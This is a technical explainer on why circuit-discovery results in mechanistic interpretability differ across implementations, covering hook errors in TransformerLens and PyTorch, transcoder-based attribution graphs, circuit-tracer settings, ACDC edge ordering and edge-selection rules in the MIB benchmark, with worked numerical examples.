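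BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each attention and MLP layer. The output of a head in layer 2 therefore passes through several normalisations before it reaches layer 9, and these alter any change in that output. Moving a hook can't fix this, because the stream is not a plain sum of earlier outputs.

OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the stream is still a sum. But TransformerLens lists OLMo 2 and BERT-style models as exceptions in which the hooks for query, key, value and MLP inputs read the stream after attention. The gradient labelled "query input" is then read after the attention layer instead of before it. A model's family name may not be enough to determine where its normalisation layers are, since OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.transformer.config* has separate block types for several placements.

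Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each attention layer and MLP. Suppose one head produces (3, 0), another produces (0, 4), and the output normalisation is an RMSNorm without a gain. The attention layer then adds (0.85, 1.13) to the residual stream. `hook_result` gives 3 for the first head's first coordinate, but only 0.85 is added to the stream. For a whole attention layer, moving `hook_attn_out` after the output normalisation fixes this, and the version 3 loader has a setting to do so. A single head has no equivalent hook point, because the scale depends on the sum of all the heads. The code has to pass each head's change through the normalisation, with the scale either frozen or differentiated.

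In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads, so query heads 0 to 3 use key head 0, and the next four use key head 1. Code that looks up keys by query head number picks the wrong key head without warning for heads 1 to 7, and stops with an error from head 8 onwards. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig* describes an option that ungroups the shared heads, giving each query head its own copy. The gradient at a shared key is the sum of the gradients at its four copies, so signed scores from an ungrouped model add up to the grouped score, but absolute scores generally don't.

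DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 compress their keys and values through a joint projection, and their queries through another. TransformerLens doesn't provide separate query, key and value inputs for these models. A team can still score one edge into the whole attention layer, but it can't compare that score with separate query, key and value scores from another model.

A copied list can also fail at the embeddings. Gemma multiplies its token embeddings by the square root of the stream's width, about 60 for Gemma-2-9B. Hugging Face's embedding module already includes this factor, and TransformerLens warns developers that scaling again at the hook would apply it twice. Edges out of the embedding would then score about 60 times too high, while all other edges stayed correct. Bloom and BERT normalise their embeddings before the first block, so TransformerLens points `hook_embed` to the vector after that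 normalisation. Code that hooks the embedding layer directly reads the vector before normalisation.

### Errors in hook code

Hooks stay attached until someone removes them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* describes a typical mistake, in which a user attaches a corrected function without removing the broken one, so both run. If a function multiplies the gradient by 0.1 and a notebook cell attaches it twice, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 100. The library's `run_with_hooks` avoids this by removing hooks after each run, but an ordinary reset doesn't remove hooks that the user marked as permanent.

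Automatic removal causes the opposite problem for gradients, because a hook can be removed before the backward pass. `run_with_hooks` runs only a forward pass. According to the documentation, users should set `reset_hooks_end` to false to keep backward hooks attached until the backward pass has finished. The gradient example in *The Hook System* omits this setting and never runs a backward pass, so its hook function never runs. If a program reuses a dictionary of gradients from an earlier prompt, a hook that fails to run leaves the old values in place, and the program computes plausible scores from the wrong prompt's gradients.

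Return values can cause two kinds of silent error. If a function builds an edited copy of an activation but doesn't return it, the model uses the original, and every patch appears to have no effect. A function meant only to store an activation may also return a detached copy. The copy has the same values, so the logits don't change, but no gradient flows back through that point. In the example with the metric $3r$, detaching the MLP's output lowers the gradient at the stream from 3 to 1. The reference code stores detached tensors but returns nothing, so the gradient is unaffected.

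Frozen parameters can also remove gradients. PyTorch doesn't record an operation for the backward pass unless at least one of its inputs requires a gradient, and token IDs never do. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends freezing parameters that the user doesn't want to update, which suits training but not attribution. If the embeddings and the first four layers are frozen, those layers have no gradients. A backward hook there never runs, because it runs only when PyTorch computes gradients for the module's outputs, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_full_backward_hook*. The reference code marks every parameter as requiring a gradient before it starts.

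EAP needs `hook_result`, the three separate head inputs and `hook_mlp_in`, but the older loader turns them off by default to save memory. The `hook_result` point exists in every model, but data passes through it only if the user has set `use_attn_result`. Otherwise, a function attached directly to that point never runs. Attention weights can also be unavailable because optimised attention kernels don't store them, so the version 3 loader makes Hugging Face models use plain attention. TransformerLens reports differences of about 0.001 in fp32 from a model that uses the default kernel, and attributes them to the order of operations.

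Hooks on ordinary PyTorch modules can also fail to run. Calling a module's `forward` method directly skips its hooks, and a hook never runs if the model doesn't call its module. In the PyTorch forum thread *Issue with Registering Forward Hooks in a Transformer*, a user had apparently hooked a linear layer that PyTorch's attention module uses only for error handling. The code in the reply hooks the whole attention module instead and takes the first item of its output tuple.

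Backward hooks on modules also omit the gradients of inputs passed by keyword, as PyTorch documents. Hugging Face's Llama code passes hidden states to its attention module by keyword, so a backward hook on that module doesn't receive their gradient. Counting how often each hook function runs and printing the shapes it receives catches most of these errors. If the code omits a source, the stored outputs won't add up to the target's input.

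## Feature sets: neurons, autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers often want finer nodes than heads and MLPs, because one MLP takes part in many unrelated computations. There are several ways to divide an MLP's output into smaller parts. If two teams divide it differently, their nodes are different objects, so the teams can have no scores in common even when both have correct code.

### Four kinds of node

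The simplest features to use are neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a constant bias.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second, wider network, called a sparse dictionary:

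$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an activation $h$, and the function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a feature. The decoder adds up one vector per active feature to approximate a target activation $y$. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of dictionary by their input and target.

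| Node | Reads | Approximates | Leaves an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The MLP's input | Nothing: it is part of the model | No |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature | An activation | The same activation | Yes |
| Per-layer transcoder (PLT) feature | The MLP's input | The same MLP's output | Yes |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature | One MLP's input | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones | Yes |

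*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that places a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every MLP, attention layer and residual layer and scores the features with integrated gradients. Neighbouring points in the residual stream carry much of the same information, so adding up residual feature scores across layers counts that information repeatedly. An edge between SAE features in different layers may pass through an MLP's nonlinearity, so its score is an estimate. Transcoders avoid this problem because their features replace the MLP.

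### Why individual scores don't match

A larger dictionary tends to split a concept among more features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no CLT feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A contribution of 0.8 from one feature in a small dictionary may be split into 0.5 and 0.3 across two features in a larger one. A cutoff of 0.6 would keep the feature from the small dictionary and drop both features from the larger one.

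The type of dictionary also changes which layers the score appears in. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers when they used per-layer transcoders (PLTs). When they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features in layer 1 replaced all seven, so a score for layer 4 would depend on which type of transcoder the team used.

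A feature's number identifies it only within one set of weights. Training starts from random values, so feature 3829 in layer 8 of one dictionary has no special relation to feature 3829 in another. Teams that want matching scores have to load the same transcoder weights, which also saves them the money of training their own. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU.

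Even a feature that two dictionaries share can have different edge weights. Suppose the feature's encoder vector is twice as long in one dictionary and its decoder vector is half as long (with any activation threshold also doubled). The feature's activation doubles, but its output stays the same. In an attribution graph, its incoming edges double while its outgoing edges don't change.

### Computing an attribution graph

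An attribution graph covers one prompt and needs no corrupted version. The computation has five steps.

1. Run the model and record its attention patterns, normalisation scales, and MLP inputs and outputs.
2. Run the transcoders' encoders on the recorded activations to find the active features.
3. Subtract the transcoders' reconstruction from each real MLP output. The remainder at each layer and position becomes an error node.
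4. Start a backward pass at each target, which is a feature's input or an output logit. Stop the gradient at MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation scales.
5. Multiply the gradient by what each source writes to the residual stream.

For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

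Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $J$ carries a vector from one layer and position to another through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The formula sums over layers because a CLT feature writes to several of them. The sum stops before $\ell_t$ because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it.

Suppose a source in layer 3 has an activation of 2. For each unit of activation, it writes 0.5 to layer 3 and 0.25 to layer 4 along the direction that a target in layer 5 reads. The edge is 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. Code written for PLTs, which write to only one layer, would give 1.0.

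This edge's value is a contribution to the target feature's input. An EAP score is a predicted change in the final metric, so the two numbers have different units and baselines.

### What is exact and what is approximate

The error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the rebuilt computation gives exactly the model's own activations and logits on that prompt, apart from rounding. Freezing the nonlinearities also makes the edges exact, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, apart from any biases that have no node. Ameisen and colleagues' printed equation for this sum leaves out the source's activation, which their edge formula includes. In the example above, code that follows the printed equation would add 0.75 instead of 1.5.

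Logits can match even when a team has loaded the wrong transcoders or fed them the wrong input, because the error nodes also absorb mistakes. For example, a transcoder may have been trained on the MLP's input after the normalisation gain. If the loader folds that gain into the next layer, the transcoder receives the wrong vector and activates the wrong features. The error nodes make up the difference, so the logits still match, but the error share is unusually large.

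The rebuilt model only approximates how the original model would respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got much worse over further layers. They suspect that the frozen normalisation scales cause much of the error in the size of the changes.

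Some steering experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. If a team freezes attention and changes feature A, the effect on a feature B that takes direct input from A follows almost automatically from the weights. A stronger test is to check whether B then changes feature C and the output as the graph predicts.

The graph also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model found "Sally" by matching the word "Aunt". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and graphs, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with an extra type of node for attention. Some paths in these graphs pass through the extra nodes, so their edges aren't comparable with those in an ordinary transcoder graph either.

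### From edges to influence

A single prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by influence. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and scale the weights of each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$ with targets as rows and sources as columns. The matrix $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$ adds up paths of every length. A node's influence is the average of its entries in the output-logit rows of $B$, weighted by each logit's probability.

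Implementations can disagree because this description allows code to set negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. Incoming edges of 3, −2 and 1 then get shares of 75%, 0% and 25%, instead of 50%, 33% and 17%. The published pseudocode also multiplies $B$ by the logit weights on the wrong side. Code that follows it literally gives every node an influence of zero, because no edges leave the logits. The definition in the main text is correct.

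Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, up to a chosen share of the total influence. Suppose four nodes have influences of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. The pseudocode keeps nodes while the running total is at most 0.8, which leaves two. Code that keeps the smallest set whose influences total at least 0.8 leaves three.

### The original method and circuit-tracer

According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski built circuit-tracer, the open library that implements this method, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. A user loads a model together with a published set of transcoders, so the available nodes depend on the model.

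The main settings are harder to establish than the method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues say that users can limit the number of features, but they give no default. The *circuit-tracer* package page, which a developer published from a fork (a separate copy of the project), lists a limit of 7,500. Another fork's instructions, copied in October 2025, list no limit. Both forks keep 98% of edge influence by default, while the example in the library's paper keeps 95%.

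| | Ameisen and colleagues | circuit-tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | An 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-3 from 0.6B to 14B |
| Transcoders | CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features; PLTs for comparison | PLTs for all of these; CLTs for Gemma-2 2B and a 1B Llama model |
| Feature limit | Optional | Optional; 7,500 in one fork, none in another |
| Nodes and edges kept | About 80% and 98% of influence | 80% and 95% in the paper's example; 80% and 98% in both forks |
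| Default intervention | Constrained patching | Iterative patching |

The forks' settings may differ from those in the official release, so teams should read the values from the version they installed. Neuronpedia's graph format has an optional field for generation settings, which makes it easier to compare graphs later.

A limit on the number of features can matter even for short prompts, because a 75-token prompt with about 100 active features per token has about 7,500 active features in total. Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive version that traces the most influential features first and counts the rest as errors, so a lower limit increases the error share.

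circuit-tracer also processes several targets at once. The forks list a default batch size of 256, so tracing 7,500 features takes about 30 batches. Apart from rounding, this batch size has no effect on a full graph, but with a feature limit it can matter. If the code updates its influence estimates only after each group of targets, the size of the group can affect which features it traces before reaching the limit.

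The library uses TransformerLens by default and can also use NNSight, which supports more models but is slower. Changing the backend changes the model code, so hooks and processed weights need to be checked again. By default, the graph starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. A graph that starts from one chosen token or from a logit difference will have different influence scores.

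Two teams can also get different results because their default intervention methods differ. Suppose feature A in layer 1 excites feature B in layer 2, and a team changes A across both layers. Constrained patching fixes the MLP outputs in those layers in advance, so B's contribution stays the same. Iterative patching recomputes B, so B's contribution changes.

### Goodfire's replication

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tries the method on a behaviour with a known mechanism, the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that particular MLP neurons suppress end years before the start year and promote later ones.

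Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens and wrote its own code to build and prune the graph. For each of the ten most likely answers to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it took the 16 features with the strongest edges. It then varied the start year across about 100 prompts and measured how strongly each feature promoted each end year.

Several features broadly matched the earlier circuit. They promoted later years, suppressed earlier ones and were active before large numbers in ordinary text. But the neurons in the earlier study adjusted to the start year, while some of the strongest CLT features barely did. One promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, and another had an effect only when the start year was 11. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even years after odd ones, and an influential one that favoured small numbers,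 which works against the task.

These differences may come from the methods used rather than from the CLT. The earlier study combined many prompts, while Goodfire selected features from a single prompt with the start year 11, so its selection was more likely to include features specific to 11. Goodfire also multiplied each feature's output directly by the unembedding. On raw GPT-2 weights, this omits the final LayerNorm's gain and mean subtraction.

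Goodfire says its CLT's 59% token accuracy is consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched that model on 50% of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two figures are comparable only if Goodfire used a similar filter.

### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but they had set every neuron below a threshold to zero. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with SAE features. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They used four sentence templates, each with 300 prompt pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

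Arora and colleagues reproduced the behaviour almost completely with about 200 neurons, counting one neuron at two token positions as two nodes. This circuit is about as small as those made of SAE features. They took their nodes before the MLP's output matrix, while earlier studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which made circuits about 100 times larger. Two teams could therefore both report "neuron circuits" that differ in size by that factor, even if neither implementation has a bug.

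Circuit size also depends on the scoring method. Integrated gradients needed more neurons than RelP, so reproducing the smaller circuit requires RelP's backward rules, including where they halve the gradient.

In a second task, the instruction-tuned version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. The count of 257 isn't directly comparable to the 200 neurons in the first task, because those 200 passed a test of sufficiency, while the 257 only passed a score cutoff on one prompt.

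A circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. The circuit for the agreement task needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness. The SAE comparison doesn't show that neurons match CLTs, because Arora and colleagues didn't test neurons and CLTs on the same model.

### Features near their threshold

Many transcoders use JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a learned threshold and returns zero otherwise. With a threshold of 2.0, an input of 2.01 gives 2.01, but 1.99 gives 0. In bf16, neighbouring numbers just above 2 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding alone can turn the feature off. The feature then appears in one team's graph but not the other's.

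Suppose a logit's whole input, 5.0, comes from one MLP. Feature F supplies 2.0, feature G supplies 2.5 and the error node supplies 0.5. If F turns off, the MLP's real output stays the same, so the error node's contribution rises to 2.5 and the total is still 5.0.

Influence changes more, because error nodes have no incoming edges. If F and G trace back entirely to the prompt's tokens, the flip reduces the share of influence that reaches the tokens from 90% to 50%. With a CLT, one flip can change the error nodes in every later layer, because the feature writes to all those layers.

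ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, has no such jump. A feature whose input drops to zero may disappear from the list of nodes, but its contribution was already tiny. Top-k dictionaries keep a fixed number of features, so a feature can turn off because another feature's activation rises above its own.

A team can recognise a flip by printing the missing feature's input and threshold in both implementations. If the inputs differ only by rounding and fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the missing node does not indicate a bug. Running both implementations in fp32 should make such flips rarer.

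### Comparing scores across feature sets

Scores from different feature sets become comparable when a team adds them up within each layer and token position. Let $\Delta m$ be the change in an MLP's output between two prompts and $g$ the metric's gradient there. If $\Delta a_i$ is the change in feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder vector and $\Delta e$ the change in the error, then

$$\sum_i \Delta a_i\,(d_i\cdot g) + \Delta e\cdot g = \Delta m\cdot g$$

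The right-hand side doesn't depend on the feature set. For example, three neurons may score −0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, while two PLT features score −0.7 and −0.1 and the error node scores −0.2. Both sets total −1.0. If the totals differ by more than rounding, the cause is the activations, the gradient or the sum, not the choice of features. CLT features have to be grouped by the layer they write to, not the layer they read from. With a zero baseline, the decoder bias also needs its own term.

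The scores must keep their signs and use the same gradient rule. In the example, the absolute scores add up to 1.2 for the neurons but 1.0 for the transcoder. Influence scores don't work either, because they use absolute values.

The error-node share measures how much of a graph its features leave unexplained. Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from another error node. The error-node share is 20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%. Ameisen and colleagues call the other 40%, which traces back to tokens, the replacement score. Their completeness score averages the explained share of each node's input, giving influential nodes more weight, so partly explained nodes still count.

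For dictionaries of 10 million features, the reported replacement scores are 0.61 for CLTs and 0.37 for PLTs, so the error shares are 39% and 63%. The completeness scores are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the two feature sets look far apart or similar depending on which score is used.

Error shares are comparable only on the same prompts and before pruning, because the scores count pruned nodes as errors. On one acronym prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The choice of prompt can matter even more. For a scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A graph built from neurons has no error nodes if it keeps every neuron, but this doesn't make the neurons easier to interpret.

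Interventions can test any feature set against the original model. When Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues reversed the "Texas" features in Gemma-2 2B and strengthened the "California" ones, the most likely answer to the Dallas question changed from Austin to Sacramento. When Arora and colleagues suppressed their "Texas" neurons in Llama, the model named the capitals of other states. Both results support the idea that the models represent the state in an intermediate step, even though the studies used different nodes and models.

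These experiments are too coarse to rank the feature sets. The Gemma experiment multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. Ameisen and colleagues often chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A fair comparison would require fixing the model, prompts, layers and size of the change in advance, then checking how well each set's scores predict the measured effects. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one CLT feature on another and the effect of ablating it. The same measurement on PLT features or neurons would give a directly comparable number.

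## Edge identity, edge order and edge selection

Two implementations can give every edge the same score and still return different circuits. A difference in any of three kinds of edge order could be the reason. Storage order is where each score is stored in an array, testing order is the sequence in which a search tries removing edges, and rank order is the order of the edges when sorted by score.

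### Storage order

Suppose sources A and B each connect to targets C and D. One library groups its array by source and the other by target.

| Position | First library | Second library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→C: 0.8 | A→C: 0.8 |
| 2 | A→D: −0.5 | B→C: 0.3 |
| 3 | B→C: 0.3 | A→D: −0.5 |
| 4 | B→D: 0.1 | B→D: 0.1 |

The libraries agree on every edge, but comparing their scores by position gives two entries that differ by 0.8 and a correlation of only 0.26. Sorting both arrays makes them match but would also hide a real bug, such as code that assigns A→D's score to B→C. The safe method is to label each score with its edge's name and compare scores that share a name. The script should also list names that appear on only one side, because a join that keeps only shared names hides missing edges.

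Edge names can also be wrong. The AutoCircuit library (package name `auto_circuit`) gives "MLP 2->A2.4.Q" as an example of an edge to patch. If both 2s are layer numbers, GPT-2 has no such edge, because a layer's attention heads run before its MLP.

The same edge name can also refer to different interventions. *How to do patching fast* points out that in the original IOI study, an edge between two heads also includes every path between them through MLPs alone, while in EAP and ACDC it means only the direct connection. If the direct connection has an effect of 0.5 and the MLP paths add 0.3, the first definition gives a score of 0.8 and the second gives 0.5.

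### Three edge lists for GPT-2 small

The size of the edge list depends mainly on whether the code gives each attention head one combined input or separate query, key and value inputs. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges with combined inputs and 32,491 with separate ones.

| Code | Query, key and value edges | Total for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Separate, judging by the total | 32,491 |
| ACDC | Separate, judging by the total | About 32,000 |
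| AutoCircuit | Separate if `separate_qkv` is on | 32,491 with the setting on, by the same arithmetic |

The ACDC figure comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which rounds it. The GPT-2 example in AutoCircuit's *Circuit Discovery* turns on `separate_qkv`.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that ACDC and AutoCircuit also count edges differently, although their underlying graphs are equivalent. ACDC includes "Direct Computation" and "Placeholder" edges, which AutoCircuit leaves out. These are probably links inside a component. For example, in a model with 144 heads, linking each head's three inputs to its output adds 3 × 144 = 432 entries to the edge list but no new connections between components.

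Miller and colleagues therefore compare proportions of edges instead of counts. This doesn't help if only one team combines the query, key and value inputs, since 1% of the edges is then 116 for that team and 325 for the other. The two teams' signed scores can still be compared if the other team adds up its three scores for each pair of components.

### Testing order in ACDC

ACDC tests edges by exact patching, so, unlike EAP, it can use the KL divergence from the full model's output. The algorithm has five steps.

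1. Start with the whole graph and sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the first node, remove one incoming edge temporarily by giving the node the source's corrupted output.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for every other node.

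Removed edges stay corrupted in all later tests, so each decision depends on the ones before it. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and edges A and B carry the same information into a node that needs only one of them. Removing either one alone gives a divergence of 0.01, and removing both gives 0.50.

| Testing order | First test | Second test | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 0.01, so ACDC removes it | B adds 0.49, so ACDC keeps it | B |
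| B, then A | B adds 0.01, so ACDC removes it | A adds 0.49, so ACDC keeps it | A |

Both runs are correct and both circuits work, but the circuits share no edges. Scoring each edge separately makes the result independent of order, but it does worse here because each edge has an effect of 0.01. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore drops both, and the divergence rises to 0.50.

Sorting from output to input leaves open which of a node's incoming edges is tested first. Conmy and colleagues treat this order as a setting. They tested edges from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and in one case they found that the order affected the results.

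The threshold limits the increase from each removal, not the total increase. With $\tau$ at 0.01, ACDC would accept 100 removals that each add 0.009, for a total of 0.9. Rounding can also determine whether an edge close to the threshold is removed, and after that the two runs test different graphs. If both programs log every decision, the first disagreement is the one to investigate.

The choice of metric can make ACDC more sensitive to edge order. Conmy and colleagues tried a version that keeps an edge if removing it moves the logit difference away from the full model's value. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and an edge contributes 1.0. If the current graph's logit difference is 5.0, ACDC removes the edge because doing so lowers the difference to 4.0, which is closer to 3.5. If the current graph is at 3.0, ACDC keeps the edge because removing it would lower the difference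 to 2.0, which is further away. In a related early run that maximised the logit difference, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

On IOI, ACDC matched the circuit that researchers had found by hand better with KL divergence than with the logit difference, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.869 and 0.589 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the docstring task, the choice of metric hardly mattered, with areas of 0.982 and 0.972.

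### Ties and signs

If two edges tie for the last place in the circuit, many sorting functions keep whichever comes first in the array, so storage order can affect which edge is selected. Exact ties are rare in fp32 but common in bf16. bf16 has only 128 values between 0.125 and 0.25, so if 200 scores fall in that range, some must be equal. A team can break ties by edge name, which gives the same result in any library.

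Whether edges are ranked by signed or absolute score makes a larger difference. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score. They note that keeping the highest positive scores would give a circuit that performs better at the task, but would discard components that push the model away from the right answer. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC similarly missed the negative heads in IOI when it optimised the logit difference.

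Signed ranking also depends on the sign convention. If edges A to D score −1.0, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, a two-edge circuit contains A and B under absolute ranking but B and D under signed ranking. If negative scores mark the edges that support the behaviour, as in the basic EAP formula, the signed circuit contains only edges that work against the behaviour.

### Top-n, greedy search and pruning

The simplest selection rule keeps the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This can leave some nodes with no path from the input or no path to the output. A node without incoming edges receives only corrupted input, and a node without outgoing edges affects nothing, so Hanna and colleagues prune both kinds repeatedly until none remain.

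A greedy search avoids part of the problem. It starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge whose target is already in the circuit, along with that edge's source. Every node then has a path to the output, though some may still lack an input.

Suppose the embedding E connects to the logits through either A or B. The scores are 0.9 for E→A, 0.1 for A→logits, 0.3 for E→B and 0.5 for B→logits. The circuit is allowed two edges. The method in the last row of the table checks every connected circuit and keeps the one with the highest total score.

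| Rule | Edges it selects | Total score after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Top-n | E→A, B→logits | 0, because pruning removes both |
| Greedy | B→logits, E→B | 0.8 |
| Best connected circuit | E→A, A→logits | 1.0 |

Pruning can change real circuits just as drastically. On subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that pruning removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. At 1,000 edges, it left 807 for EAP and 916 for EAP-IG. A paper that reports "1,000 edges" should specify whether that is the count before or after pruning.

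The word "greedy" is also ambiguous. The pseudocode by Hanna and colleagues compares all eligible edges in the graph at each step. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Hanna and colleagues a "layer-by-layer" algorithm that works backwards from the output. Code that finishes one layer before starting the next can select different edges under the same limit on the number of edges.

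### Circuit size in the MIB benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares circuits made of edges, whole nodes or parts of nodes, so it needs a common measure of size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in source $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit, where a neuron is one coordinate of any activation vector. If the circuit includes 192 of a source's 768 coordinates, each of that source's edges counts as 0.25. Dividing the sum of these counts by the number of possible edges gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

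Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so early nodes add many more edges to a circuit than late ones. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges (396 to later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the logits), or 1.26% of the graph's edges. A head in the last layer has two. A node circuit limited to 1% of the edges can't contain any head from the first layer, which helps explain why node methods scored poorly on the benchmark.

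MIB measures faithfulness, scaled so that the full model scores 1, for circuits of up to ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges cover half the width of the curve, while those with up to 1% cover a hundredth. A selection rule could therefore greatly improve small circuits but barely change either measure.

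### Better selection from EAP-IG scores

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only the selection step. They first found that the sign of an edge's score can depend on the prompts. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores for GPT-2 on IOI, as did 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. These percentages exclude only edges with mean scores within a millionth of zero, so many of the edges that changed sign may be too weak to enter a small circuit.

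They tested three changes to the selection step.

- Bootstrapping draws prompts with replacement to make ten new datasets, scores the edges on each, and drops edges whose confidence interval doesn't lie clearly on one side of zero.
- A positive-negative ratio reserves a share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score. With a ratio of 0.6 and ten edges, six places go to the highest positive scores.
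- Integer linear programming searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score within the budget, as in the last row of the table for A and B.

The bootstrap filter is less strict than it appears. For $\tau$ resampled datasets, the interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores. Since $\sigma$ already estimates the uncertainty in the average score, dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval too narrow. With a mean of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.03 and ten resamples, the interval runs from 0.001 to 0.039. The edge therefore passes a test against zero, although about a quarter of resamples would give it a negative score. More resamples narrow the interval, so two teams need to use the same number of resamples to get the same circuit.

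The table gives results on the public test sets. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the table uses its easy subset. The new method combines integer programming with the ratio when the metric is CMD and with bootstrapping when it is CPR.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
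| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

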